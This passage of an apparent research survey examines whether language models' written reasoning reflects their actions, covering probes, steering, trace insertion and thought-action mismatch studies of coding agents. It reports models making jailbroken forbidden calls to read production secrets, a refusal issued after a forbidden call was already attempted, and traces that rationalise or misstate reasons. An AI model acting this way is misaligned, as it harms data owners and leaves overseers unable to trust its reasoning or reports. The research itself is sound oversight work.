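The researchers describe the result as a gap between knowing and doing, and attribute most of the errors to the step from the model's belief about whether it needs the tool to the call itself. That attribution is less secure than the mismatch itself. They trained the "belief" probe on the true need, so the better the probe works, the more closely the supposed belief matches the truth and the more of the error has to fall in the second step. The finding still matters for interpreting early probes, which might succeed because the activations represent the problem's difficulty or topic, while the choice to act depends on something else.

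Writing before acting can also change the choice. When the researchers asked the models to write a single "yes" or "no" on whether a tool was necessary before answering the question, the decision to call one changed on between 18% and 49% of arithmetic problems.

### When the steering acts

How to interpret the steering results depends on when the vector was applied. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the vector from activations before the reasoning, but added it both while the model read the prompt and at every step of generation. The vector could have changed a choice the model had already made. It could also have influenced each sentence of the trace so that the trace led to a different call, or raised the probability of the marker that opens a tool call after the trace ended.

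The results without a trace help a little to tell these apart. If the push worked only by changing an early choice, it should work about as well when the model skips the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B it worked less well in all four comparisons, and on When2Call the flip rates were less than half as high. Having a trace made the push more effective, perhaps because the steered reasoning led the model to make the call, or perhaps because the push had more tokens over which to build up. In either case, the experiment doesn't isolate a decision made before reasoning.

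Wu and colleagues steered the models once, at the last prompt token, by adding 0.7 times the difference between the average activations for two tools. Fifteen invented tools gave 210 ordered pairs, such as from weather to search, and the researchers tested each pair on a request they had left out of the averages. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the generated call switched to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs.

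At the final layer, this edit can change only the first token the model writes. It couldn't turn `get_weather` into `get_news`, because both names begin with the same token. The edit might therefore only make one name more likely. To test this, the researchers compared their direction with one that only raises the score of the target tool's name. In the middle layers of the three models they examined, their direction switched more calls, which is evidence that it affects the choice of tool as well as the name the model writes. It worked less well on ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, where it usually moved the call to the right subject area but reached the right tool in only 23% to 37% of pairs.

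The prompt in these experiments already contained the opening of the tool call, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name. The model had no room to reason, so the choice had to be present at that point, however models choose. The experiments don't show whether the choice would already be present several hundred words earlier, before a reasoning trace.

### A decision that forms during the trace

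Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, did use a text-only baseline with a reasoning model, and their results suggest the opposite. Their assistant follows a conversation among several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It might speak, for example, because the group has accepted an incorrect deadline. The conversations are synthetic, and speaking is the right choice at only about 13% of the decision points.

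The researchers used Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without a trace on the same weights. With a trace, the model spoke at 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 98.9% without one, but it missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. The researchers also trained a copy to output the decision immediately. This copy made better decisions overall than the reasoning model, scoring 0.620 against 0.536 on a measure that weights speaking and silence equally, but it produces no trace to inspect.

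Many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue, while the moments for speaking came from specially built scenarios, so a probe could score well by telling the two sources apart. Mendi and Bent therefore compared examples only within the same type of intervention. They also chose the best layer using only the training examples, and fitted a text-only classifier to the word frequencies in the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for predicting what each version of the model went on to do.

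| Version of Qwen3-8B | Words of the prompt alone | Activations before any trace | Activations after the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Direct classifier | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

Activations before the trace predicted the reasoning model's decision barely better than counting words did, and the difference was smaller than the variation between test splits. The direct classifier's early decision was almost perfectly readable, so the method can find a decision at the end of the prompt when the model has made one there.

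Further probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace scored between 0.64 and 0.68, still close to the baseline. Almost all of the rise came at the end. By then the trace may well have stated its conclusion, so the final probe might only be detecting those words. The high final score is therefore weaker evidence than the low early one.

The model's internal state already held information about the scenario before it began to write. Each scenario contained one of five kinds of gap, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. A probe at the end of the prompt identified the kind with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, compared with about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the trace, balanced accuracy had dropped to 0.335. Mendi and Bent think the model first represents what kind of situation it is in, then works out what to do about it.

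An early score near the baseline could mean that the conversation is a close call and the outcome depends on which trace the model happens to sample, which no probe could predict in advance. The trace would then settle the decision, but not necessarily through good reasons. The result also depends on the contexts tested. The main probes used reconstructed three-line contexts, but on full conversations the activations did contain a modest early signal beyond what was in the text. Mendi and Bent therefore don't claim that the model never decides early.

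One study tested whether the content of the trace mattered by cutting traces off halfway and letting the model decide. This changed 27.7% of the decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all of the changes were towards speaking, which is what the model usually does when it doesn't reason. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format that keeps the model in its reasoning mode, so the 27.7% figure doesn't show that decisions depend strongly on the missing half. The fair comparison is between half a real trace and filler. Real reasoning left 12.6 percentage points more of the decisions unchanged, a modest effect that is very unlikely to be chance.

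The researchers then tried to strengthen this dependence by reinforcement learning. The reward was

*r* = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where the first term is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, and dep is 1 if finishing the trace gives a different decision from cutting it short. A correct decision that relied on the rest of its trace thus earned 1.3 instead of 1. It didn't help. The gap between real reasoning and filler was between 6.3 and 11.0 points in three training runs, no better than the 12.6 points of the untrained model. With a reward for accuracy alone, three runs gave 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points, so chance differences between runs were larger than any difference between the rewards.

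Mendi and Bent convincingly attribute the failure to the reward, which didn't include the filler comparison. A model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of some reasoning text, regardless of its content. Esakkiraja and colleagues propose, but haven't tried, a reward that penalises a model when a probe can confidently predict its action before the trace. If early probes mostly detect information from the prompt, this would penalise the model just because the request was easy.

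### The same methods on a model trained to reason

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used probes and steering to study answers instead of tool calls. Its five main models, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, follow instructions and write out their steps when prompted, but they are not reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to deliberate. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about the battle of Iwo Jima that mentions an iPhone contains an anachronism.

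Probes applied before the trace predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and on judgments of acceptable behaviour, but the range was 0.688 to 0.878 on logical deduction. Reasoning also generally helped most on deduction, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%. For most combinations of model and task, replacing the trace with three dots changed no more than a fifth of the correct answers, which suggests that the models often didn't need the trace.

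Steering changed many answers, generally more often than random perturbations of the same size did. Some of the resulting traces contained an invented premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others kept their premises but ended with a conclusion that contradicted them. For example, one trace included the premise that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stand, but concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

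Cox and colleagues see cases like the limes as evidence that the steering bypassed the written reasoning. But they steered at every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, and they acknowledge that the steering may have acted on the final choice of words. That could be what happened with the limes. Many of the steered traces also had faulty reasoning. In a sample of 200 that the researchers used to check their judge, the judge had first labelled 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

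The results were much weaker on GPT-OSS-20B, the one model in the study trained to reason. Early probes scored considerably lower than for the other models on every task except anachronisms, where they still exceeded 0.9. Steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason makes its answer depend more on the trace and less on any early inclination.

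That is plausible, but results from one model can't establish it, and the steering may have failed for technical reasons. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique. They did train probes on it and found that its decisions to call a tool were strongly predictable before the trace, although the early predictions matched the late ones less often than in their two main models. Training to reason evidently doesn't remove the early signal in every task.

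### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement could come from differences in how far the prompt determines the answer. A model can tell whether a volume control can play a song once it has read the request and the tool list. It can't tell as readily whether an assistant should interrupt a discussion, or how a chain of logical relations works out. Probes applied early do well on the easy questions and poorly on the hard ones, sometimes on the same model. If this is right, a model may make easy choices while reading the prompt and harder ones while writing the trace, and a longer trace on an easy request may add little.

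The pattern has exceptions. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms from 75.2% to 87.0%, even though the probe predicted the model's final answers almost perfectly before the trace began. The no-reasoning test used different instructions and examples, which may account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that an early signal isn't enough to conclude that the trace was useless.

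A text-only baseline on When2Call would show how much of the high early score comes from obvious clues in the prompt. Adding the steering vector only while the model reads the prompt, and not during the trace or the call, would test more directly whether an early inclination survives the reasoning. Until someone does both, the evidence from Esakkiraja and colleagues supports an early inclination that often predicts the call, but not the stronger claim that the model has already decided. The direct classifier in *Why2Speak* shows what an early decision looks like, but researchers trained it to decide without reasoning.

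None of these experiments used a full coding agent. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing an agent loop, using twenty simulated airline-service tasks in which they replaced the models' tool calls with the tool indicated by the activations. The change in success rate ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points across five models, so the tools read from the activations were a poor substitute for the models' own choices. They did not test steering in an agent loop, and their attempts to control an argument's value failed even in single calls.

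Many of the important choices in coding are in the arguments to a tool call. Nearly every step of a coding agent ends in a tool call, so predicting that there will be one is uninformative. Predicting `edit_file` is more useful, but a developer would still want to know whether the agent is about to edit `auth.py` or the failing test, and what it will write there. An edit may be hundreds of tokens long, and the model could choose the file early and work out the change much later.

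In a long task, it is also less clear what "before the reasoning" means. By the seventh step on the login bug, the context contains the file contents, the test results and, on most current systems, the reasoning from the first six steps. If the agent wrote in step three that it would edit the test once it had confirmed the credential lifetime, a probe at the start of step seven could predict the edit very well. The choice would precede the reasoning for step seven but would still have come from the reasoning written in step three.

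## Does the written reasoning steer the action?

Even if a model leans towards one tool call early on, the reasoning it writes afterwards may strengthen that inclination, overturn it or make no difference. Researchers have tested which of these happens by forcing models to act before they finish reasoning and by changing what the trace contains.

A researcher can force an action by cutting a finished trace partway through and adding a short phrase that makes the model choose immediately. Recording the probability of each option at many cuts shows how the preference develops. Suppose the login agent has to choose after each sentence of a twenty-sentence trace. After each of the first six sentences, it would edit the failing test. After the seventh and every later sentence, it would edit `auth.py`. Sentence seven is the commitment point, because the preferred action doesn't change after it.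 If the decision to edit `auth.py` first appears in sentence eighteen, a reader learns of it eleven sentences late.

Changing the text tests more directly whether it influences the action. A researcher might swap in a trace from another run, insert a sentence in favour of editing the test, or corrupt the numbers in a calculation. If the action changes, this shows only that the text can affect it.

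### Commitment in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both methods on an agent, gpt-oss-20b, that moved through a nine-by-nine text grid. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent held the key, but none of its earlier moves. The agent then wrote a trace (median length 1,480 tokens) and chose LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN.

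The researchers forced a choice at up to 80 points in each trace, for 1,276 decisions in 95 runs. If *â*ₖ is the most probable move at cut *k*, the commitment point is

*K* = min { *k* : *â*ⱼ = *â*ₖ for all *j* ≥ *k* }

The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the trace. On average, the model's eventual move had a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the final quarter. The rise was almost the same when the trace was cut off before it mentioned any candidate move, so the model wasn't just repeating a move it had already named.

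In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify a sentence that stated the final choice. The forced preference had settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, with a median lead of 523 tokens. This lead depends on a strict definition, under which the sentence had to draw a conclusion and name the chosen move, and no later sentence could mention a different one. A trace that concluded RIGHT and then explained again why LEFT was blocked would count as undecided until it named RIGHT again. A human reader might well have guessed the move earlier.

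The word "commitment" also suggests more finality than the measurements support. The preferred move can lead by only a small margin, and the probability of the eventual move did not stay above 0.8 until a median of 65% of the way through the trace. The preference switched six times on average before settling. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance of at least one more switch. Every finished trace has a commitment point by definition, but nobody could identify it while the model was still writing.

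gpt-oss-20b labelled 68% of its own sentences before the commitment point as reading or restating the grid, compared with 29% afterwards. The share labelled as working on the solution rose from 25% to 45%. Much of the text that looks like working out a move therefore came after the model had begun to prefer that move consistently. This later text could be checking, planning further ahead or rationalisation, and the forced choices don't show which.

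Okcu and colleagues also asked the model, at successive points in 46 traces, whether there was a wall on each side, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times between sentences, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In three other decisions, the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked, correctly reported that the way was blocked. The questions may have drawn out information that the model hadn't used when it chose. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an agent acts on every correct fact it can state.

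The belief-action gap in the paper's title is an attempt to measure this failure. The researchers used probes to estimate which state the model represented, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. The gap is the expected value that the chosen move loses compared with the best single move under that estimate:

*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*s*, *a*′)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *a* is the chosen move, *a*′ is any available move, *g* is the inferred value of the state that a move leads to, and E is the average over the states *s* that the model might be representing. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. Over the same comparison, the share of held-out cases in which probes located the agent exactly fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on what it represented, without making its representation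 of the grid more accurate. The measure is rough, though, because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

### Changing the words, then the activations

To test whether the written reasoning influenced the move, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the trace from another decision that had ended in a different move. They did this for 396 mismatched pairs, using roughly the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the trace. The move from the transplanted trace received an average probability between 0.60 and 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that originally followed the prompt. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced move in only 5.8% of cases.

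Much of the text in these traces describes the grid, so a transplanted trace could give the model a false position. The model may have acted on that position rather than on an argument about where to go. A coding agent could similarly act on a wrong credential lifetime if its trace misreported the value in a file that was still in its context.

The shortest transplants gave an odd result. In the main experiment, when a trace was cut within its first tenth, the model gave the eventual move a probability of only 0.35 in the trace's own context. Yet with the 10% transplants, it gave that move about 0.6 or more in the wrong context. The mix of moves in the pairs might partly explain this, because the model had strong defaults. With no trace, it gave RIGHT a probability of 0.66 in decisions that ended in RIGHT, but gave UP or DOWN only 0.14 in decisions that ended in those moves. If many of the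 transplanted traces came from decisions to go right, some of their apparent influence would be due to the model's default preference for RIGHT.

A smaller edit also worked. At 240 points in the traces, the researchers added a sentence in the model's own style, in which it appeared to recheck the grid and conclude that the second most probable move was correct. They then made the model choose a move. In the 201 cases where the suggested move wasn't the one the model eventually made, the results depended on how strongly the model already favoured its eventual move.

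| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the content of the inserted sentence. Such a control matters because meaningless filler changed many of the assistant's decisions in *Why2Speak*. But the sentence inserted in the grid world gave a conclusion without reasons, so the result shows that a written conclusion can steer the next choice, not that the model weighs the reasons in its trace. The model also had to answer immediately. If it could have kept writing, it might have checked the claim against the grid and rejected it.

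Inserting one sentence could reverse most choices, even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95. A commitment point halfway through therefore shows that the second half of the actual trace did not change the model's preference, though a different second half might have.

Editing the activations was much less effective. The researchers edited them at about the last twelve tokens before the forced choice, where a readout could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Replacing the activations at all of these tokens with those from a trace that favoured another move produced that other move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

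Words can affect the model only through its activations, so these results don't show that words control the model and activations don't. The inserted sentence named the desired move, while the activation edits affected a short stretch of tokens and left the rest of the trace for the model to use. The readout also predicted how decided the model was, which is different from which move it preferred. Cox and colleagues also had little success with gpt-oss-20b, so it may be hard to steer. Okcu and colleagues had no steering direction known to work on it, so the failure is hard to interpret.

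### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how much reasoning larger models produce after their answers have stabilised. They gave DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps.

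Researchers tried to identify the model's final answer at each point in a trace in three ways. They forced the model to answer, applied a probe that combined activations from all the text so far, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text had indicated an answer yet. They call the reasoning performative when the probe can identify an answer that the text doesn't yet show to Gemini.

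On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On one question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in R1's eventual answer before the reasoning started. Yet R1 wrote in its trace that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

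Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace, with a value near 0 meaning that they rose at about the same rate. For R1, the value was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. The contrast was much weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Because the measure doesn't capture a constant gap in accuracy, R1's value of 0.012 doesn't mean that the trace revealed everything the probe could detect. The probe stayed somewhat ahead of the monitor on the hard questions.

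Some reasoning on easy questions did matter. When asked what a `print` statement would output in Python 3, R1 first leaned towards the Python 2 answer. At step 38 it wrote that the versions differ, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Across R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, moments such as backtracking or a sudden realisation occurred 0.045 times per step in ordinary traces, and 0.020 times per step in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. That drop of about half is too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur almost exclusively alongside large shifts in belief. The researchers also found no consistent order between the words and the shifts. In R1, written reconsiderations tended to follow changes in the probe on easy questions, and in GPT-OSS they tended to come first.

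Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) cut reasoning traces off after each sentence and looked for the largest jump in the model's confidence in its answer. They call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. Okcu and colleagues instead looked for the model's last switch of preference, which may occur at a different point. Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic and science problems. For gpt-oss-20b on one mathematics benchmark, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest.

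The grid-world study found a more gradual change in the same model. Part of the difference may come from averaging, since sudden jumps at different points in different traces average out to a smooth curve. The repeated switches before commitment suggest that the model also wavered more when choosing a move than when solving a mathematics problem.

The boundary's position depended heavily on the model. The Gemma model often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found the most performative reasoning on the easiest questions. But Scalena and colleagues had removed the easiest questions by dropping every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning added less than 0.5 to its confidence,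 so both groups could be right about the questions they kept. In the grid world, the median commitment point was 0.32 for the shortest quarter of traces and 0.60 for the longest, which is also what one would expect if easier decisions settled earlier.

*When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) also reports variation between tasks, in a pilot study that used a different method. It estimates how much the answer depends on the written reasoning by patching the model's hidden states. The score was near 0 for many question-answering items and as high as 0.56 for some logic problems.

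Scalena and colleagues call the sentences after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95%. When they altered half of the numbers, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

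The model could still read the correct working in that condition, which should have made changes to the later text less likely to affect the answer. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. Much like the inserted sentences in the grid world, the later text can evidently have an effect when it contradicts the earlier reasoning, even if it has none when it agrees, so "redundant" would describe it better than "epiphenomenal".

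Stopping the model early tests whether the rest of its reasoning is redundant. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux once their probe's confidence reached 95%. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. In the other study, a probe-based stopping rule lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on logic puzzles from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens. The probe sometimes triggered too early, and on those runs the missing text may have been important.

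### Wrong reasons inserted into an agent's trace

In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Their training method shows a model an expert's next action and an alternative that the untrained model proposed. The model reasons about the two and earns a reward mainly for choosing the expert's action, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

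The researchers then compared the original Qwen3-8B with the trained version on 400 new pairs of actions. Each model chose after writing its own reasoning, without reasoning, or after a plausible but wrong rationale that the researchers inserted as though the model had written it.

| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct without reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
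| Correct after the wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the wrong rationale | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The last two rows don't add up to 100% because, after the wrong rationale, the original model's output matched neither action in 16% of cases, and the trained model's in 21%. Some of the trained model's apparent resistance therefore came from outputs that matched neither action.

Reasoning traces can control the original model's actions, since it usually followed a rationale that someone else had written (81.75%). But the model was no more accurate with its own reasoning than without it. That reasoning could still have changed some choices for the better and about as many for the worse.

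A hypothetical version of the login bug shows why the two results are compatible. Suppose the agent edits `auth.py` in 90% of runs, with or without a trace, because the test results make the fault obvious. When it does write a trace, the trace always identifies `auth.py` as the source of the bug. A researcher then inserts a paragraph attributing the failure to the test, and the agent edits `auth.py` in only 10% of runs. The agent's own trace didn't change the rate because it repeated what was already clear from the context, but the inserted paragraph lowered the rate by 80 percentage points because it added a claim that the context didn't support.

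In the earlier notation, an insertion measures how *p*(*a* | *c*, *r*) changes when the researcher picks *r*. But whether the agent's own trace was decisive depends on which traces it would actually write and what it would have done without them. An alternative is resampling, in which the model itself writes the replacement text. *Thought Branches* (2025) used resampling to show that unmentioned hints influence a trace gradually, an effect that a single conspicuous inserted sentence imitates poorly.

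By contrast, the trained model's own reasoning raised its accuracy by 5.75 percentage points, and the model followed the wrong rationale much less often. Measuring faithfulness by sensitivity to inserted text would therefore suggest that training made the traces less faithful, even though they now helped the model more.

### When ignoring the trace is the right thing to do

This kind of resistance would make an agent more reliable, which developers want, but it would also make the trace a worse explanation of what the agent did. If an agent wrongly wrote in its trace that credentials never expire, a good agent would still notice the expiry code in `auth.py` and fix it. A developer reading the trace would then see a false premise followed by a correct edit, with nothing to connect them.

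When an agent acts against a claim in its reasoning, the trace is still an accurate account if the agent writes down the correction before acting. For example, it might write that the claim about credentials was wrong, give the line of code that refutes it, and then edit `auth.py`. If it edits the file without writing any of this, the trace no longer explains the edit. Liu and colleagues let the model complete only its final choice after the inserted rationale, so it couldn't write a correction. Their experiment measures silent resistance and can't show whether the model would have explained itself if given the chance.

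In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o, let it generate the remaining steps, and had another model compare the new answer with the old one. He counted nearly identical answers as a violation of faithfulness, even if the agent had corrected the reversed step in writing. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, he made the agent start from a denial that humans cause global warming, and it still reached almost its original answer.

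Khanzadeh takes such cases as proof that the reasoning is superficial and the decisions are made elsewhere. Yet he also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and went back to its usual answer. The trace then contains a mistake, a correction and an answer that follows from the correction, as a faithful trace of a change of mind would. His score can't distinguish such an agent from one that ignored its reasoning altogether.

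The size of the study is also unclear. The paper describes a dataset of 500 queries but discusses an audit of 30 traces, with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The rates for the separate subjects can't come from those 30 traces, because a rate that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 traces and a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23, which makes 35 in total. The agent answered questions and, as far as the paper reports, took no actions with tools. The difference between recall and mathematics agrees with the better studies, but the percentages deserve little weight.

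*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* uses a design closer to real agents. It holds the evidence fixed and tests whether the final answer is more likely to be supported by that evidence when the model writes out its reasoning than when it gives only an answer or continues from edited reasoning. This would separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of what the tools returned. The abstract gives no model, sample size or result, so it doesn't yet provide evidence either way. The study also concerns the final answer, while a developer may care more about why the agent ran a particular command.

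The grid-world study is the strongest evidence here about actions, but its agent started each step without its earlier moves or reasoning. A coding agent's tool call may depend on a sentence it wrote several steps before, as in the earlier example where the agent planned a test edit in step three. Forcing the agent to choose an action at the moment it writes the sentence would miss that effect.

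## Do coding agents do what their reasoning says?

In recorded sessions, a reader can compare each stated intention with the tool call that follows it. This check is cruder than editing traces or activations, but it works on full coding agents. If the login agent writes that it will look for other uses of the retry function, and its next call searches for that function, the intention and the call match.

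A trace can match the agent's action and still be unfaithful, because the stated reason may be a rationalisation. In the deadline example, an agent that edits the test because of the deadline but gives the credential lifetime as its reason still does what it said it would. An innocent-looking trace can also come before code that cheats. A mismatch is more informative because it at least rules out the stated plan as the explanation for the action.

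### How often thoughts and actions disagree

The most direct study of this question, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), examined 40 runs from each of three agents that are now old. About ten of each agent's runs succeeded. RepairAgent, which ran on GPT-3.5, repaired known bugs and had to test every fix. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, and AutoCodeRover, which wrote patches without testing them, worked on reported issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark.

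The researchers divided the runs into 2,822 iterations, each with a thought, an action and a result. They read through the thought-action pairs, developing labels as they went and discussing uncertain cases. They counted a pair as aligned if, for example, the agent thought about inspecting a function's uses and then searched for calls to it. The table shows how often the action did not follow from the thought.

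| Agent | Mismatches in successful runs | Mismatches in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 4.8% |

For RepairAgent, 1 of the 10 successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of the 30 failed ones. Bouzenia and Pradel call the link with failure strong, but part of it comes from run length, since failed runs averaged 40 iterations and successful ones 22. If every iteration had a 1.4% chance of a mismatch, 43% of 40-iteration runs would contain at least one, compared with 27% of 22-iteration runs. The sample is also small enough that, if mismatches had nothing to do with success, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 8% of the time. And an agent that is already stuck may be more likely both to fail and to write calls that don't fit its thoughts.

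In one RepairAgent run, on a bug called Compress_13, the agent's action did not match its reasoning. By iteration 5, the agent had found a plausible fix, and it wrote in its thought that the fix was successful and all tests had passed. It then set out to refine the fix, but its tool call contained an empty fix. At iteration 6, it wrote that the previous fixes had not worked. The run continued to iteration 38, although the correct patch had been available at iteration 6. Nothing in this account suggests a concealed reason for submitting an empty fix. More likely, the model failed to write the arguments that its plan required and then misread the result.

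Nobody appears to have repeated this labelling on 2026 coding agents. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, classified the actions in 143,209 runs but did not inspect the reasoning traces. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) compares what agents did in 20,574 real sessions with what developers had asked for, and counts a failure only if the developer objected in the conversation. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of how coding agents are built, still relies on Bouzenia and Pradel for mismatch rates.

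Those rates may not apply to current agents, partly because their tool calls have changed. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 tool calls per task, down from 24.4 for GPT-5.4, and it made 72.1% of its recognised edits through Python scripts written inside a shell command. One such call can search, edit and test, so it might follow part of a stated plan and depart from the rest.

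How often a model's actions appear to contradict its reasoning depends on how the comparison is made. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), three models played Texas Hold'em and wrote their decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted that line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program instead looked for the last phrase like "should raise" in the model's free text, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The text often mentioned options that the model later rejected, and the program mistook them for decisions. A similar program run on coding traces could make the same mistake, since an agent may discuss several edits before choosing one.

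The low rates offer limited reassurance, because the model only had to repeat a decision it had just written. More errors occurred earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42%, well above the 16.7% it needed to justify staying in. It restated a rule under which it should raise, then decided to call because its hand was marginal. Comparing the stated decision with the action would have missed all 218 such departures from its own rule, 99.5% of which were in the cautious direction.

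### Traces that name a risk before a forbidden call

A trace can also contain a warning against the action that follows. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) asked six models for restricted data, such as patient records or production passwords. Most requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The tools were imitations that returned invented data.

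The researchers used a keyword classifier to sort 4,972 runs with forbidden calls in settings where nothing blocked the call. The classifier put 222 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 254 such runs (87%) in a category for acknowledging the risk and then acting anyway.

In one example, a prompt asked Claude to play an "evil confidant" while managing servers. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as a jailbreak and resolved to follow proper security practices. It then argued that it could still use the tools because they had their own access controls, and tried to read four production secrets, including a database password. This call contradicts the resolution in the middle of the trace but fits the argument at the end, so whether the action matches the reasoning depends on which sentence the reader compares it with.

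Cartagena and Teixeira call this pattern "rationalized abdication", which implies that the argument about access controls was an excuse. But the agent may have made the call because of that argument. In this run the controls did exist and blocked the attempt, so the example is not one of the 222. Those runs had no such controls, so the same argument would have been based on a false belief.

The 87% figure covers only runs that ended in a forbidden call. It excludes runs in which Claude named the risk and then didn't make the call, so it can't be used to measure how well a warning in the trace predicts the action. Across the three kinds of system prompt in the study, Claude made a forbidden call in about 17% of jailbreak runs. In the rest, it often called no tools at all.

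The labels are also uncertain because they came from keyword matching, and nobody measured the classifier's error rate. Across all six models, it assigned 629 of the 636 unsafe legal runs to the same category. The researchers acknowledge that words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" may have triggered it, and those words would appear in many legal tasks whether or not the model had noticed a risk. Keywords can also miss real warnings. A separate detector with ten fixed patterns would have missed the "evil confidant" trace, which discusses the jailbreak at length. Only Claude and DeepSeek returned any reasoning, so the labels for the other four models had to come from other text.

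The study's main measure is a different contradiction, between the model's final answer and its earlier tool calls. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final answer in 266 runs, and in 211 of them it had already attempted a forbidden call. In some of those 211 runs, the model may have fetched the data and then declined to share it. Because the refusal came after the call, it is evidence about how the model reports its actions, not about the reasoning that preceded them.

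### False beliefs about files and state

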